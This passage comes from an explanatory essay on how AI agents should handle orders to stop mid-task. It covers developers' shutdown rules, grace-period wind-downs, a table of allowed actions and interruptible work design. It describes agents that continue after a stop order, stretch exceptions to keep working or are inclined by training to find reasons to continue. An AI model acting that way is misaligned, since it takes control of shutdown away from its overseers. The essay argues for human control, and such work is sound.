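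The developers' rules for their own models focus on whether a model accepts being stopped. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, though it may voice disagreement. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to evade shutdown. It also requires any agreement about an agent's independent work to include a time or condition at which the agent must stop unless someone renews its permission. THE Journal reported that Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

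OpenAI's expiry condition helps with handovers because it makes one kind of stop predictable. An agent whose permission ends at 17:00 can avoid starting a ten-minute transfer at 16:55, but it can't prepare in the same way for someone pressing the stop button without warning.

### Finishing a dangerous step after an order to stop

Suppose the agent with the customer records is ordered to stop just after it has deleted an original and before it has written the copy. Stopping at once would lose the record, but taking half a second to write the copy would disobey the order, at least literally.

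There is a good case for letting the agent finish. The person who gave the order almost certainly wanted to prevent harm and could not have known that the order would arrive at the worst possible moment. People routinely interpret orders by their purpose. If a manager tells a cook to stop work, the cook turns off the gas first, and no reasonable manager would call this disobedience. An agent that always stops immediately will also make people reluctant to press the stop button, for fear of breaking something.

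The case against letting an agent finish a step that is dangerous to leave is that the agent has to judge the danger, and it may have been ordered to stop because its judgement is wrong. The Cruise car moved to reach a safer position, which would have been correct if its software had interpreted the collision correctly. The same error made the movement dangerous and made it look justified. The firefighters who wanted the car to stay where it was could see what its software had missed.

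An agent can also easily stretch an exception for important steps. Yue's agent could have described the whole inbox as one operation that would be untidy to leave half done. Developers usually reward agents in training for completing tasks, which may well incline the agents to find reasons to continue. A person who sees an agent still running 40 seconds after an order to stop can't tell whether it is closing a file or ignoring the order. People no longer control an agent that decides when they may stop it, even if it usually decides well.

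A ship's officer who completes a turn before handing over the watch is following a standing rule, and nobody with authority has ordered the turn to end. If the master ordered it to end, the officer would have to obey, so the practice isn't a precedent for continuing after an order to stop.

Stopping at once causes some losses that a little more time would have prevented. The operator can foresee these losses and design the work to avoid them, but nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might misjudge a situation. So when an agent is stopped, it should not be the one to decide what to finish.

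### A wind-down fixed in advance

The operator can still give the agent time to close its work by deciding beforehand how much time it gets and what it may do in that time. An agent that carries out the agreed wind-down and then ends is obeying the order to stop. The operator should allow an action during the wind-down only if leaving the work as it stands would cause harm that grows or becomes permanent.

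| Situation when the order arrives | What the wind-down allows |
|---|---|
| The agent has deleted a customer's old record but not yet written the copy | Write the copy and log it |
| It has paid INV-42 but not sent the receipt | Log that the receipt is still missing |
| A payment request has timed out | Log the payment as unresolved, and don't try again |
| It is deleting emails from a list | Delete nothing more, and log the last deletion |
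| It has booked a flight but not the hotel | Log the flight and the deadline for cancelling it |

The agent may complete a step only in the first row. A successor can send the receipt an hour later just as well, even though sending it now would take a few seconds and probably do no harm. The person who pressed the button may also have done so because the agent was writing to the wrong address, and a short list leaves less room for that kind of mistake.

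A person also needs a second command that stops everything immediately, for cases in which winding down might do damage. Someone who sees an agent writing corrupted copies, for example, wouldn't want it to write one more. The person chooses between the two commands, and accepts the risk of a half-finished step by choosing the faster one. The button labels should make the difference clear, with wording such as "Stop within 30 seconds" and "Stop now, may lose the current record".

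Other software can carry out the wind-down instead of the agent. A database can undo an incomplete transaction without help from the program that started it, and a harness can write a saved copy back to the old system. The model can then stop at once while simple, tested software cleans up. This removes most of the worry about the agent's judgement, since the software follows the same few steps regardless of the model's output. It works only for steps that someone has prepared in advance, so an agent with free use of a terminal can always create situations that the harness can't clean up.

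Some steps take longer than any reasonable grace period. Converting a large live database might take 40 minutes, and stopping halfway could leave a hospital without its appointment system. Before starting such a step, the agent should ask for explicit approval and tell the person how long it will take, what interrupting it would do and how to reverse it. The person may decide to wait until night. If they approve the step and later order a stop, the agent should still obey, because they know what the interruption would do and may have learned that continuing would be worse.

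### Work that can stop at any moment

Finishing and obeying conflict only when stopping would do damage, and how often that happens depends largely on how the agent works. In the customer records case, the dilemma disappears if the agent copies and checks each record before deleting the original. If the agent also logs each record as it goes, it has no reason to ask for more time to update its notes.

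Splitting an irreversible action into smaller steps also helps. If an agent has to send an announcement to 5,000 customers, it can send it in groups of 50 and log each group, so that a stop between groups leaves a clear list of who has received it. If a single command sends all 5,000 emails over several minutes, the person has no good moment to intervene, and after killing the command somebody has to reconstruct the list from the mail server.

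Keeping the old records until the copies have been checked temporarily doubles the storage needed, and logging every action slows the work. Some steps, such as sending a signed contract, can't be divided. But each step that an operator makes safe to interrupt shortens the wind-down list, which makes the list easier to test.

Operators can measure how well this is working by having the harness record what each agent did in its grace period and how long it took. If an agent regularly needs 25 of its 30 seconds, its work is probably badly arranged, and a longer grace period would hide the fault. Operators can also stop test runs at random moments and have a successor continue from each one. If the successor finishes correctly after 200 such stops, including some with no grace period, operators have good reason to believe that people can press the stop button without checking with the agent first.
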